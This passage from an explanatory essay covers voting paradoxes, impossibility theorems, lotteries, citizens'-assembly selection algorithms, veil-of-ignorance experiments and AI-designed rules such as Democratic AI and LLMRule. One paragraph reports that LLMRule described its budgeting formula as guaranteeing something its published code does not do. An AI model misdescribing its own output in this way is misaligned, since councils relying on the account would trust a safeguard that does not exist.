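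Switching to another rule doesn't remove the cycle. Felsenthal (2010) lists it among the paradoxes of voting and notes that all known procedures are subject to it. A different rule will produce a winner or a tie from the committee's ballots, but if there is a winner, two of the three members will prefer another option.

### What the impossibility theorems imply

In the 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow approached the problem from the other end. He wrote down some properties that a good rule should have, and asked whether any rule could have them all. In one common version, the rule must turn people's rankings into a ranking for the group, and it must meet four conditions:

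1. It works whatever rankings people submit.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
3. The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two. Theorists know this as independence of irrelevant alternatives.
4. No one person's ranking always becomes the group's ranking.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all of them.

The Borda count fails the independence condition, as the 55 ballots show. Suppose the town's lawyer announces that nobody may build housing on the site, and the clerk strikes it from every ballot and recounts. With four options left, the garden has 98 points and the playing fields have 93. The winner has changed from the playing fields to the garden, although no resident has changed her mind about either and housing was never going to win. Pairwise majority doesn't have this weakness, because each contest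 involves only two options, but it can produce a circle like the parks committee's instead of a ranking.

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related theorem about strategic voting. Under any rule that picks one winner without using chance, there is some set of ballots for which a voter does better by misstating her preferences, as long as at least three options can win and no voter is a dictator. For example, 12 residents rank the bike park first, the garden second and the playing fields third. If they all vote honestly under the Borda count, the playing fields win. If one of them instead puts the garden first and the playing fields last, the garden rises to 135 points, the playing fields fall to 134, and she gets the garden, which she prefers.

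An advisor that recommends a rule must therefore decide which good property the town should do without. Recommending the Borda count means accepting that a losing option can affect the result, and that a majority may prefer another option to the winner, in return for a rule that uses people's full rankings. *Aggregation*, a chapter from a Stanford textbook, says that the choice of method "is itself a value judgment". The chapter also describes a weaker independence condition that the Borda count meets, which allows the comparison of two options to depend on how many others a voter places between them. Whether that weaker condition is good enough is also a question of values.

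The theorems don't make all rules equally bad, because a rule that breaks a condition for some possible set of ballots may rarely do so in practice. Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, propose measuring how often rules for electing committees violate such conditions, or axioms, across many kinds of electorate. Knowing how often a rule violates an axiom is more useful to a town than knowing only that it can. But the frequency varies a great deal with voters' preferences, and the town would still have to decide how many violations of one axiom are as bad as one violation of another.

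### What different lotteries do

Lotteries avoid some of these difficulties, but different kinds of lottery can give different odds. In the earlier example, where 60 residents wanted the bike park and 40 wanted the reserve, drawing one resident's name gave the reserve a 40 per cent chance. A random ballot, in which the clerk draws one completed ballot and carries out the choice marked on it, gives the reserve the same chance, while a coin toss raises it to 50 per cent.

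If the aim is to please as many people as possible, majority rule does best. It pleases 60 residents, compared with an average of 52 under a random ballot (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40) and 50 under a coin toss. If the same two groups had ten such disputes, the minority would never win under majority rule, but would win four times on average under a random ballot and five times under a coin toss. A random ballot also gives residents no reason to lie about their favourite, because a ballot matters only if the clerk draws it, and then it alone decides the outcome. Caiata and colleagues include a version for electing committees, called "Random Serial Dictator".

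The lotteries also differ in whether the person who writes the list of options can change the odds by splitting one option into several. Suppose the town offers two designs for the bike park, one with a café and one without, and one design for the reserve. If the clerk puts one slip per option into a hat, the chance of getting some kind of bike park rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With nine bike park designs it would be 9/10. Under a random ballot the chance stays at 60 per cent, because the 60 supporters divide between the two designs.

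Near-copies can also change the result under ordinary voting rules, but which side they help depends on the rule. Under plurality, the extra design could make the bike park lose, since its supporters might split 30 to 30 and leave the reserve ahead with 40. Under the Borda count, a near-copy can help its own side. Suppose there is one bike park and two versions of the reserve, and everyone prefers the same version. The 60 bike park supporters give the bike park two points each, for a total of 120. The preferred version of the reserve gets one point from each of them, as their second choice, and two from each of its own 40 supporters. It wins by 140 to 120, although 60 per cent of the residents put the bike park first.

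Whoever writes the list must therefore judge what counts as a separate option. The café could reasonably be listed as a separate proposal or left as a detail for later. The random ballot makes that judgment harmless, but it gives the less popular use a 40 per cent chance of winning.

### Quotas and selection in citizens' assemblies

The town might prefer to let a citizens' assembly decide. An assembly has many more settings than a ballot, beginning with who sits on it. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method. The organisers invite thousands of people at random, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. Some groups, such as graduates, accept more often than others, so a simple draw from the pool would give them too many seats. To prevent this, organisers set quotas, upper and lower limits on the number of members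 with each trait. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.

Quotas give volunteers unequal chances. Suppose that half the town's adults are graduates, but the volunteers are 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates. If the organisers reserve five of the ten seats for each group, each graduate has a 6.25 per cent chance of a seat and each non-graduate has a 25 per cent chance. A draw without quotas would give every volunteer a 10 per cent chance, but the panel would have eight graduates and two non-graduates on average. If graduates mostly want the reserve and non-graduates mostly want housing, the choice between these designs could decide the recommendation.

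Both designs have a good claim to be fair. Quotas make the panel resemble the town, while equal chances treat the volunteers alike, and some political theorists regard equal chances as the best argument for sortition. Flanigan and colleagues accept the quotas as given and make the chances as equal as they can be within them. Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, works as follows:

1. The program finds some panels that meet all the quotas.
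2. It works out how to divide probability among those panels so that the volunteer with the lowest chance has as high a chance as possible.
3. It searches for another panel that meets the quotas and would improve this result the most.
4. It repeats the calculation with the new panel, and stops searching when no further panel would help.
5. It keeps the lowest chance at that level, raises the second-lowest as far as possible, and continues up the list.
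6. It draws one panel at random, using the probabilities it has found.

The search in the method's middle step makes it practical. There are usually far too many possible panels to list, but the fairest lottery needs only a small number of them.

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, an older program that fills the seats one at a time and uses a rule of thumb to avoid breaking the quotas. Their data came from ten real panels that six organisations in Europe and North America had recruited. In the largest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4 per cent. LEGACY gave the unluckiest volunteer a chance of at most 0.03 per cent, while the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was 2.6 per cent. Across the ten panels, LEXIMIN's lowest chance was between 26 and 65 per cent of an equal chance. In a typical pool, LEGACY gave nearly half the members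 a lower chance than LEXIMIN gave anyone.

The people LEGACY nearly always passed over had several traits that were too common among the volunteers. According to the researchers, such people in most pools would have to volunteer about 100 times as often as the average person to make up for being passed over, which is impossible when 2 to 5 per cent of all those invited say yes.

These figures measure people's chances of getting a seat. Nobody reran an assembly to see whether a LEXIMIN panel would have recommended something different. In the one pool where the researchers checked, the two programs represented combinations of a few traits, such as young women, about equally well. The evidence that LEXIMIN is fairer to volunteers is strong, but any effect on what assemblies decide is only inferred.

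The quotas can have a more obvious effect. Suppose the organisers of the ten-person panel allow four to six seats for each group. LEXIMIN would then seat six graduates every time, because that raises the lowest chance of selection from 6.25 to 7.5 per cent. This would probably give the supporters of the reserve a majority, though few residents would think to question the margin that allowed it.

Someone also has to choose which traits get quotas. Five traits with four categories each make 1,024 combinations, more than a panel of 40 can represent. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) notes that organisers may set quotas on some combinations, such as gender with race, and treat a trait like income separately. For the stadium site, a quota for renters might matter more than one for education, and a designer who leaves out the renter quota is deciding whose differences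 are relevant.

Later researchers have questioned the idea of fairness behind LEXIMIN. A graduate in the example could raise her chance from 6.25 to nearly 24 per cent by claiming not to have a degree, if nobody checked. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) attributes this weakness to the way LEXIMIN raises low chances without limiting high ones, which lets people greatly improve their chances by faking some traits. An alternative called Minimax limits the high chances but often leaves many volunteers with no chance. Choosing between them means deciding how much exclusion is worth accepting to prevent cheating.

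*Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes making the draw as random as the quotas permit. If there are no other constraints, every panel that meets the quotas is equally likely. The quotas alone then determine everyone's chances, which is attractive because organisers have to justify the quotas anyway. The designer has one fewer choice to make, but the four-to-six margin would still affect the outcome. The method would seat six graduates about 77 per cent of the time because more of the possible panels have six.

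Before anyone volunteers for a national assembly, its organisers may also have to choose which municipalities will get letters. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) offers methods for this and tests them on data from Germany's assembly on nutrition. One of its requirements is that, among the municipalities contacted, a larger one never gets fewer letters than a smaller one.

### Who sets the question and picks the experts

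A well-balanced panel can still be given a narrow question. If the town asks how to use the stadium site, members can compare the reserve with housing. If it asks how many homes the site should have, they may reduce the number, but a reserve is no longer an obvious answer. The body that commissions an assembly usually sets its subject, as Ireland's legislature did for the assemblies whose work led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. In Fort Collins, voters had narrowed the range of uses by rezoning the land before the city drew any names.

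Experts are a separate source of influence. Flanigan and colleagues, quoting the political scientist James Fishkin, describe the ideal as a panel that can weigh competing arguments and question people with different points of view. Somebody has to invite those people, and a panel that hears from an ecologist and a housing officer will learn different things than one that hears from two ecologists. In a value dispute, this matters even if the experts agree on every fact, because each draws attention to different facts.

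A town can share these choices out, for instance by letting each side name a speaker or letting the members ask for more witnesses. But then it has to decide which sides exist. Three organised groups want the reserve, the bike park and the housing respectively, and a fourth group of residents, who haven't organised, may want the town to sell the land and cut taxes.

How much these choices matter also depends on how much power the assembly has. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* describes roles that range from giving advice to making the decision. If the assembly only advises, a council can correct for a badly chosen speaker, but it can also ignore a recommendation it dislikes.

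### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Veil-of-ignorance designs are supposed to stop people from favouring themselves. But they still need a principle for comparing policies, and people who know nothing about their own position can disagree about that. Suppose two policies for the site would benefit three groups of residents as follows:

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Lowest | Average |
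|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 10 | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| Y | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Rawls thought that people behind the veil would protect themselves against the worst position. This principle, called maximin because it maximises the minimum, selects Y. The economist John Harsanyi thought that they would treat every position as equally likely and choose the highest average, which selects X. Both choices respect the veil, since neither depends on knowing which position one will occupy.

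Rawls's principle that inequalities should be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged", which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes, applies to the main institutions of a society. He didn't intend this maximin rule for every local decision. A town that uses the veil of ignorance to choose a stadium site is extending his idea, so it can't cite his authority for the answer.

The answer also depends on whom the designer counts. Suppose a fourth group lives just outside the town boundary and would get 5 under X and nothing under Y. If the designer includes this group, the lowest benefit is 4 under X and 0 under Y, so maximin switches to X. The average still favours X, by 8.75 to 6. Including the fourth group therefore removes the disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi, even though each option gives the original three groups the same benefits as before.

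What people know behind the veil is another setting. Rawls's veil hides people's places in society and traits such as race, gender and abilities, according to *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*. Rawls also withheld the odds of landing in each position. In the three-group case, a designer who thought this excessive might tell the residents that 70 per cent of them belong to Group 1, 20 per cent to Group 2 and 10 per cent to Group 3. The expected benefit would then be 6.4 under X and 6.8 under Y. Someone following Harsanyi's principle would now choose Y, so a detail of the briefing can matter more than the dispute over principles.

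### What people chose in the veil experiments

Rawls and Harsanyi both predicted what rational people would choose, and researchers have since studied what ordinary people choose. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, ran five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with an AI assistant and three other players, who were really computer bots. The four players had fields of different richness, and a larger harvest meant a larger bonus. The participant chose whether the assistant would follow a principle of helping the worst-off players or one of collecting as many trees as possible, which meant working in the richest fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and the others learned it afterwards.

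In the opening study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, although with 239 participants the estimate was very uncertain (between 2.7 and 37.6). Two larger studies, with about 890 participants each, gave ratios of 2.6 and 2.2. In one of these, people steered a figure around a virtual field instead of reading about the harvest. The effect also appeared when the researchers told participants that the other players were bots, which is odd because the choice then helped no real person.

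The researchers also tested whether people stood by their choices. After the game, each participant got a new field at random and chose again for another, hypothetical round. Some now had a selfish reason to switch. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen to help the worst-off behind the veil kept to it in this situation, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. The veil made little difference among people who had chosen the largest total harvest. Only 29 per cent of those who had chosen it behind the veil kept to it, compared with 33 per cent of those who had known their field.

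This gives some support to Rawls's prediction, and the participants' reasons seem to support it too. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51.2 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for only 6.5 per cent. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have cited fairness to justify a choice made for other reasons. They also played for a bonus of at most £1.50 per game, and none had to reach agreement with anyone.

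The wording may also have mattered. In the final study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed the results only as bar charts. They no longer found a significant effect on people's choices. The study had 235 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect, but it suggests that a designer who summarizes the principles may influence which one people choose, even when the distributions are the same.

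The list of principles is also a setting, and this list had only two. In earlier experiments, Frohlich and colleagues found support for a mixed principle, which guarantees everyone a minimum and then makes the total as large as possible. People who agreed on this principle would still have to agree on the minimum, which can change the outcome. In the example with three groups, a minimum of 5 rules out X and selects Y, while a minimum of 4 permits both and selects X.

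### When the choice matters little

A different procedure doesn't always bring a different result. If the town has only two options, all five voting rules in the 55-voter example reduce to majority rule. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never lets extra support hurt an option. An advisor then has almost no choice of voting rule, although somebody must still reduce the list to two.

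Broad agreement among voters has a similar effect. An option that more than half of them rank first will win under plurality, a runoff, successive elimination and pairwise majority, but it can lose under the Borda count, as the two versions of the reserve showed.

Some disputes are easier to settle because the options have a natural order. Suppose five residents must decide how many acres to leave wild, their ideal amounts are 0, 2, 5, 6 and 10, and each prefers amounts closer to her ideal. Majority cycles can't occur here, and the middle ideal, 5 acres, beats every other amount in a majority vote, so the town can adopt it. The resident who wants 6 acres gains nothing by asking for 10, since the middle answer would still be 5. But the residents may instead see the decision as a choice between a reserve, a bike park and a block of flats, which have no natural order.

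Evidence about how often voting rules disagree is mildly reassuring. Fishburn (1974), in *Paradoxes of voting*, simulated elections with random sets of rankings and concluded that the most extreme paradoxes are very unlikely in practice. However, real voters don't rank candidates at random, and two rules can pick different winners without producing an extreme paradox. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) reports that ranked-choice voting and a two-candidate runoff rarely give different winners in real elections. The Oakland election was an exception, because Resnick would have won under plurality or a runoff, but the ranked-choice count elected someone else. A handful of ballots for write-in candidates made the difference. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, plurality, ranked-choice voting and the Borda count each give a different winner.

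The same holds for the other families. One of the ten panels that Flanigan and colleagues studied had 70 volunteers for 24 seats and quotas that ruled out few combinations. The lowest chance any volunteer had of a seat was roughly 15 per cent under LEGACY and 20 per cent under LEXIMIN, so replacing LEGACY with LEXIMIN made much less difference. If policy X had given the three groups 7, 10 and 16, every group would have done better than under Y, and Rawls and Harsanyi would both have chosen X.

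## How AI systems have designed procedures, and what people decided for them

The choice of rule can change the winner, so a town that gets a rule from an AI has reason to ask how the AI arrived at it. Researchers have described two AI systems in enough detail to show how they arrived at their rules. One designed a rule for sharing money among the players of a game, and the other wrote rules for spending public money on projects that residents vote for. In both cases, several decisions people made before the AI started shaped the rule it produced.

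### A game about sharing money

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, describe a system they built at the AI company DeepMind to design a rule people would vote for. They tested the system on a four-player game. In each of ten rounds, every player gets some coins and privately decides how many to put into a common fund, keeping the rest. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a rule then divides it among the players.

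Suppose four players have 10 coins each and the rule divides the fund equally. If all four contribute everything, the fund grows from 40 to 64 and each player gets 16. If one player keeps her coins, the fund grows from 30 to 48, everyone gets 12, and she ends the round with 22. Each player does better by keeping their coins, but if they all do, each ends with 10.

In most versions of the game, one player got 10 coins a round and the other three got fewer. Three familiar views about fair distribution then recommend different rules. Suppose the richest player contributes 5 of her 10 coins, while the others have 4 coins each and contribute 4, 2 and 0. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6, and the rules divide it as follows:

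| Rule | Basis of payment | Gave 5 of 10 | Gave 4 of 4 | Gave 2 of 4 | Gave 0 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Share of one's own coins contributed | 4.4 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 0 |

Which row is fair is a value dispute, though each player also has money at stake.

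The rules also affect how much there is to divide. When 756 people played under them, contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more, but the richest player did not. A rule can therefore lose votes by letting people benefit from others' contributions while giving little themselves, by leaving the players very unequal, or by taking so much from the richest player that she stops contributing.

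### How the system found its rule

Koster and colleagues could not have thousands of people vote on every rule the AI might try, so they trained it mostly on simulated players. They worked in five steps:

1. They collected the choices of more than 4,000 people who had played earlier versions of the game.
2. They trained neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples, to imitate how those people contributed.
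3. They gave each simulated player a way of voting. The more one rule had paid her compared with another, relative to the coins she started with, the more likely she was to vote for it.
4. They trained a further network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. It divided the fund in simulated games, and its score was the number of votes it won against a rival rule.
5. They tested the resulting rule on new people and used the new data to improve the simulated players.

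Koster and colleagues chose the liberal egalitarian rule as the rival in training because it had won a tournament between rules that blended the three views in different proportions. They ran the tournament with the simulated players.

They also restricted what the AI could design. The network received only the current round's coins and contributions, so it could not reward or punish anyone for earlier rounds, and it had to treat all four seats alike. These limits kept the rule simple enough to draw as a two-dimensional chart.

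The rule that emerged resembles the liberal egalitarian one, since it pays people mainly according to the share of their own coins they contribute. But it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. Training produced this penalty, which nobody had programmed, because it won votes. Koster and colleagues conclude that people in such games prefer rules that punish free riders.

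### What the players voted for

Real players then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order, and voted for the one they wanted to use in a final set of rounds.

| Rival | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated rational players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 63.3% |

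The margin over the liberal egalitarian rule may be slightly smaller than reported. Koster and colleagues report 951 of 1,744 votes, but their counts for the separate versions of the game add up to 951 of 1,768, or 53.8 per cent.

That margin also depended on how equally coins were divided among the players. When all four had 10 coins, the AI's rule won 64.5 per cent of the votes. In the two most unequal versions combined it won 47.4 per cent, which Koster and colleagues do not consider reliably different from half. In the most unequal version alone, where three players had 2 coins each, it won 43.5 per cent, although simulated voting had predicted a narrow win with 51.3 per cent.

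Small differences between these figures may be due to chance. When everyone has the same number of coins, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules pay out the same amounts, yet the AI's rule won 59.9 per cent against one and 64.5 per cent against the other.

The rule in the table's fourth row came from the same kind of training, also aimed at winning votes, but its simulated players tried to maximise their own returns instead of imitating real people. When players had unequal numbers of coins, the rule paid most of the fund to the three poorer ones, who formed a majority. With real people playing, the richer players stopped contributing, and even the poorer ones ended up worse off. When everyone had the same number of coins, the two AI rules did about equally well.

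Wrong assumptions about how people behave can therefore produce a bad rule even if the goal is sound. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about the AI Economist, an earlier system that set taxes for simulated workers to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. It chose marginal rates above 50 per cent for everyone and up to 80 per cent for people on lower incomes, a policy that Tacchetti and colleagues consider unlikely to be politically acceptable.

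The contest with human referees is weaker evidence than it looks that an AI designs better rules than people do. Koster and colleagues recruited 61 former players as referees, trained them for up to an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The referees gave too little to poorer players who had contributed most of what they had. But they divided the fund afresh each round instead of writing a rule in advance, and they had practised on only a few games, while the AI had trained on about ten million simulated ones. The liberal egalitarian rule, which comes from political philosophy, is a better human competitor. The AI's rule won only 51.8 per cent of the votes against it in the version of the game that the referees played.

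### What a blind vote can show

The players knew the two rules only as "referee A" and "referee B", each with its own colour and symbol. Koster and colleagues do not report telling them that an AI had designed either one. Neither distrust of machines nor admiration for them could therefore have affected the votes, which makes the votes useful for judging the rule itself. They support the view that a rule can suit the people under it whoever wrote it. But they can't show whether people would accept an AI as the author of their rules. Testing that requires experiments in which people know the source.

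The votes are also limited evidence of consent. The players never read the rule and had to infer it from the payments they saw. They voted mostly in their own interest. Koster and colleagues asked seven questions about the referees after the vote, and by far the best predictor of a player's vote was which referee she thought would make her better off. None of the questions measured whether the losers consented.

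Players rated the AI's rule as more transparent or predictable than the strict egalitarian rule, although equal shares are easier to predict. Koster and colleagues call this result incongruous. Players may have rated the rule they preferred higher in every respect, since those who called a referee more transparent also tended to vote for it. If so, a town that asks residents how transparent an AI's rule is may learn mainly whether they like it.

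Each group used a random ballot, although Koster and colleagues describe the vote as a majority election. If three of the four players voted for referee A, the fourth player's choice still had a 25 per cent chance of winning.

The AI's training had no comparable protection for minorities, because the score counted only votes. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the method risks a "tyranny of the majority". They consider the risk smaller in their game, where the poorer players are the majority, and suggest that designers could add protections for particular groups to the score. They also deny that their results support "AI government". They think an AI may help develop policies, but elected people should decide whether to put them into effect.

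Later work has removed the need for researchers to choose a rival for the AI's rule. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a version of the method that starts with a random rule. People play two rounds under it and vote for the one they prefer, then the system trains a new rule on those votes and repeats the process. After about seven cycles, its rule was more popular than strong human-designed ones. Researchers still decided that popularity was the goal. Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that people who know their choices will train a rule may change how they play to influence it. Residents who expected an AI to learn from their comments could change what they say for the same reason.

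### Budget rules written by a language model

Koster and colleagues had to chart their network's behaviour to find out what its rule was. The system in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, called LLMRule, produces short programs that people can read. In participatory budgeting, residents mark the public projects they approve of, and a rule selects a set of projects that fits the budget. LLMRule searches for such rules as follows:

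1. The researchers describe the task to GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, and ask it for a formula that gives each project a score. They repeat the request until they have 20 formulas.
2. A program tries each formula on real elections. It funds projects from the highest score down, skipping any that no longer fit the budget, and grades the results.
3. The language model receives some of the existing formulas, with better ones more likely to appear, and writes new ones. Some prompts ask for a completely different approach and others for a modification.
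4. The program keeps the best 20 formulas, old or new, and repeats the process for up to 20 generations.

If the best formulas stop improving, the language model also writes new prompts for itself. A run typically takes about half an hour.

The grade, or fitness, combines utility and fairness. Utility is the voters' total satisfaction, which the researchers measured either by counting the funded projects each voter approved or by adding up what those projects cost.

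The fairness score is based on groups of voters who agree. If 40 per cent of voters approve the same project, for example, and it costs no more than 40 per cent of the budget, the group is entitled to the satisfaction that project would give. The score compares what each group's worst-served member gets with what the group is entitled to, caps the result at 1, and averages the results over all such groups.

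For each election, the program takes the rule's utility as a share of the greatest possible utility and subtracts 1 if the fairness score is below a threshold. The rule's fitness is the average of these results. A rule that reaches 80 per cent of the greatest utility in each of ten elections but misses the threshold in one has a fitness of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A rule that reaches 95 per cent but misses the threshold in four has a fitness of 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55. The search therefore favours the fairer rule, but a rule with some unfair results can still score well if its utility is high enough.

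The researchers set the threshold at the highest average fairness that any existing human-designed rule achieved on the training elections. In effect, they asked the AI to match the fairest of those rules and do better on utility.

One of the resulting formulas is short enough to work out by hand:

score = √(approval share) ÷ (1 + cost ÷ budget)

Suppose a town has a budget of 100 and 100 voters, and must choose among four projects.

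| Project | Cost | Approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50% | 0.442 |
| B | 20 | 40% | 0.527 |
| C | 30 | 36% | 0.462 |
| D | 50 | 25% | 0.333 |

For A, the square root of 0.5 is 0.707, and dividing it by 1.6 gives a score of 0.442. B and C have the two highest scores, in that order, and together cost 50. A comes third but costs more than the remaining 50, so the town spends that money on D. If the town had ranked the projects by approval alone, it would have funded A and B and left 20 unspent.

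Which result is better depends on how the town measures satisfaction. B, C and D have 40 + 36 + 25 = 101 approvals between them, compared with 90 for A and B. But if each approval counts for as much as the project costs, A and B win by 3,800 to 3,130. The search produced this formula for the cost-based measure, even though A and B score higher on it, because of the fairness requirement. C's supporters are entitled to their project because they are 36 per cent of the voters and it costs 30 per cent of the budget. A's supporters are not entitled to theirs, since they are half the voters and it costs more than half the budget.

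### The Method of Equal Shares

The main human-designed competitor is the Method of Equal Shares, which Dominik Peters, Grzegorz Pierczyński and Piotr Skowron set out for participatory budgeting in 2021. It divides the budget equally among voters, who can each spend their share only on projects they approve of. In the version that measures a voter's satisfaction by the number of funded projects she approves of, the method repeatedly funds whichever project costs its supporters the least per person. It stops when no remaining project's supporters have enough money left to fund it.

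In the example, each voter has a share of 1. A's 50 supporters can't raise 60, and D's 25 supporters can't raise 50. B's 40 supporters pay 0.5 each. C's 36 supporters can then raise 30, as long as no more than 12 of them have already paid for B. The town therefore buys B and C, which leaves half the budget. If it spends the rest on the most popular project that still fits, it also buys D, which is the same result the AI's formula gives.

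The method often leaves money unspent, so towns usually need an extra step to spend the rest. The researchers compared LLMRule with several versions of the method on real ballots from 617 elections in the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands, including the smaller elections on which they trained the system. The table gives the averages for 225 elections with at least 1,000 voters, none of which the system had trained on. It uses the cost-based measure of utility.

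| Rule | Share of greatest possible utility | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by approval | 0.971 | 0.686 |
| LLMRule | 0.814 | 0.901 |
| Equal Shares (cost version), rest spent | 0.797 | 0.927 |
| Equal Shares (count version), rest spent | 0.722 | 0.959 |
| Equal Shares (count version) alone | 0.391 | 0.824 |

LLMRule produced slightly more utility than the best version of Equal Shares but was slightly less fair. In smaller elections it did slightly better on both measures. When the researchers measured utility by counting projects, ranking by approval already reached 0.984 of the greatest possible utility in the large elections. LLMRule reached 0.986 but had a worse fairness score. The AI's rules are therefore competitive with the best human ones, and their advantage depends on what the town decides to measure.

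### A good average and a proven guarantee

Mathematicians have also proved that, in every possible election, the count version of Equal Shares gives at least one member of each entitled group at least as many approved projects as the group is entitled to. This property cannot be established from an average. LLMRule's formulas have no such proof, and the researchers leave such guarantees to future work.

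The published formula can't have this guarantee, as a simple case shows. Suppose that 80 of the 100 voters approve the same five projects, the other 20 approve only a sixth project, and every project costs 20. The formula scores each of the majority's projects 0.745 and the minority's project 0.373, so the town spends its whole budget on the majority's five projects and the minority gets nothing. Under Equal Shares, the 20 voters pool their shares and buy their project, while the majority buys four of its five.

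Yet Equal Shares alone scored 0.824 for fairness in the large elections, lower than LLMRule. The score depends on the worst-served member of each group, while the Equal Shares guarantee protects only one member. Leaving money unspent also lowers the score. But LLMRule's average of 0.901 could mean that nine groups in ten get everything they are entitled to and the tenth gets nothing. Members of the tenth group would then have a complaint that Equal Shares rules out, and LLMRule's good results in other elections wouldn't resolve it.

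A town can use both rules by applying Equal Shares first and then spending what is left with the AI's formula. This keeps the guarantee, because funding extra projects never takes anything away from anyone. In the large elections, this combination scored 0.768 on utility and 0.947 on fairness. Its utility is lower than that of the AI's rule alone, but it gives losing groups a guarantee they can check.

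Being able to read a formula also matters because the AI's description of it may be wrong. For elections in which voters give projects points, LLMRule produced a formula and described it as ensuring that the projects voters value most are selected. The published code doesn't do this. In any election with at least as many voters as projects, the relevant lines only raise negative scores to zero, so a highly valued project can still lose. A council that adopted the rule because of the description would be relying on a safeguard that doesn't exist, but anyone who can read a few lines of Python could find the mistake.

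### Learned voting rules

Other researchers have trained neural networks to act as voting rules. An and Du (2026) survey this work in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. Some networks imitate existing rules that take too long to compute exactly. These networks can give an answer quickly, and they often match the original rule on ordinary sets of ballots.

But a network can match a rule's results and still lack the properties that made people want the rule. An and Du report that networks can imitate a rule accurately while often violating the axioms that define it, especially on ballots unlike those they trained on. This is probably because many axioms matter only in unusual cases. Suppose the town adopted a rule to prevent an option from losing because it gained support. A network might agree with that rule in 99 elections out of 100, but let an option lose this way in the remaining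 one.

Researchers can instead train a network directly on the axioms, by lowering its score whenever it violates one. This has produced rules that differ substantially from any well-known rule. Researchers have also further trained networks that imitate a standard rule to reduce a particular fault, such as the paradox in which a voter gets a better result by not voting. These methods make violations rarer in the cases tested, but proving that a learned rule satisfies an axiom is an open problem, according to An and Du.

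Designers can also choose a voting rule without noticing. Early networks often behaved like the Borda count even when their designers trained them to imitate something else. An and Du note that a standard way of training chatbots on people's preferences also combines those preferences much as the Borda count does. Designers who use this method adopt a particular way of weighing disagreements, even if they meant to take no position on how to weigh them.

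Lazar and Manuali's point about losing voters applies to these networks too, since a resident can't check thousands of numerical weights by hand. An and Du describe research that approximates a network with a simpler rule people can read. The town could consider adopting the simpler rule but would have to test it separately, because it can differ from the network in just the cases that matter.

### What people fixed and what the AI found

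The two main systems divided the work between people and AI in similar ways.

| Part of the design | Democratic AI | LLMRule |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Win as many players' votes as possible | Reach as much of the possible utility as it can, subject to a fairness penalty |
| Model of the voter | Imitates real players and votes by relative payout | Is satisfied by the number or cost of approved projects |
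| Human-designed baselines | Liberal egalitarian rule as the rival in training | Existing budgeting rules, used to set the threshold |
| Fairness threshold | None | Highest average fairness among the baselines |
| Form of the rule | No memory, and equal treatment of every seat | One score per project, funded from the top down |
| What the AI found | Payment by relative contribution, with almost nothing below about half | A formula that weighs approval against cost |

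People made most of the choices that were openly about values, and changing one can change the rule. With a different model of the voter, the first system produced a rule that drove away the richest player. In the second, a town's choice between the two measures of utility would depend on whether it thinks a costly park should count for more than a cheap bench or the same.

Still, the AI's rule is more than a technical finding. It returns almost nothing to a player who contributes a quarter of her coins, and nobody at DeepMind decided that she deserves so little. Someone could approve of the objective, which was to win votes, without accepting every rule that serves it, and might think this penalty too harsh on a player with only 4 coins. People can raise that objection because Koster and colleagues studied the rule and published what it did.

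Neither study shows what happens when a community lives under a rule designed by an AI. The players of the investment game used the winning rule for only four more rounds. LLMRule's formulas ran on ballots that residents had cast under other rules, and some residents might have voted differently if they had known that a project's cost would lower its score. Tacchetti and colleagues describe most such research as proof of concept and report that the people who do it don't consider AI-designed mechanisms ready for real use. But cities do sometimes change their voting rules. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* reports growing momentum for fairer voting methods in Aarau, Switzerland, and in Polish cities.

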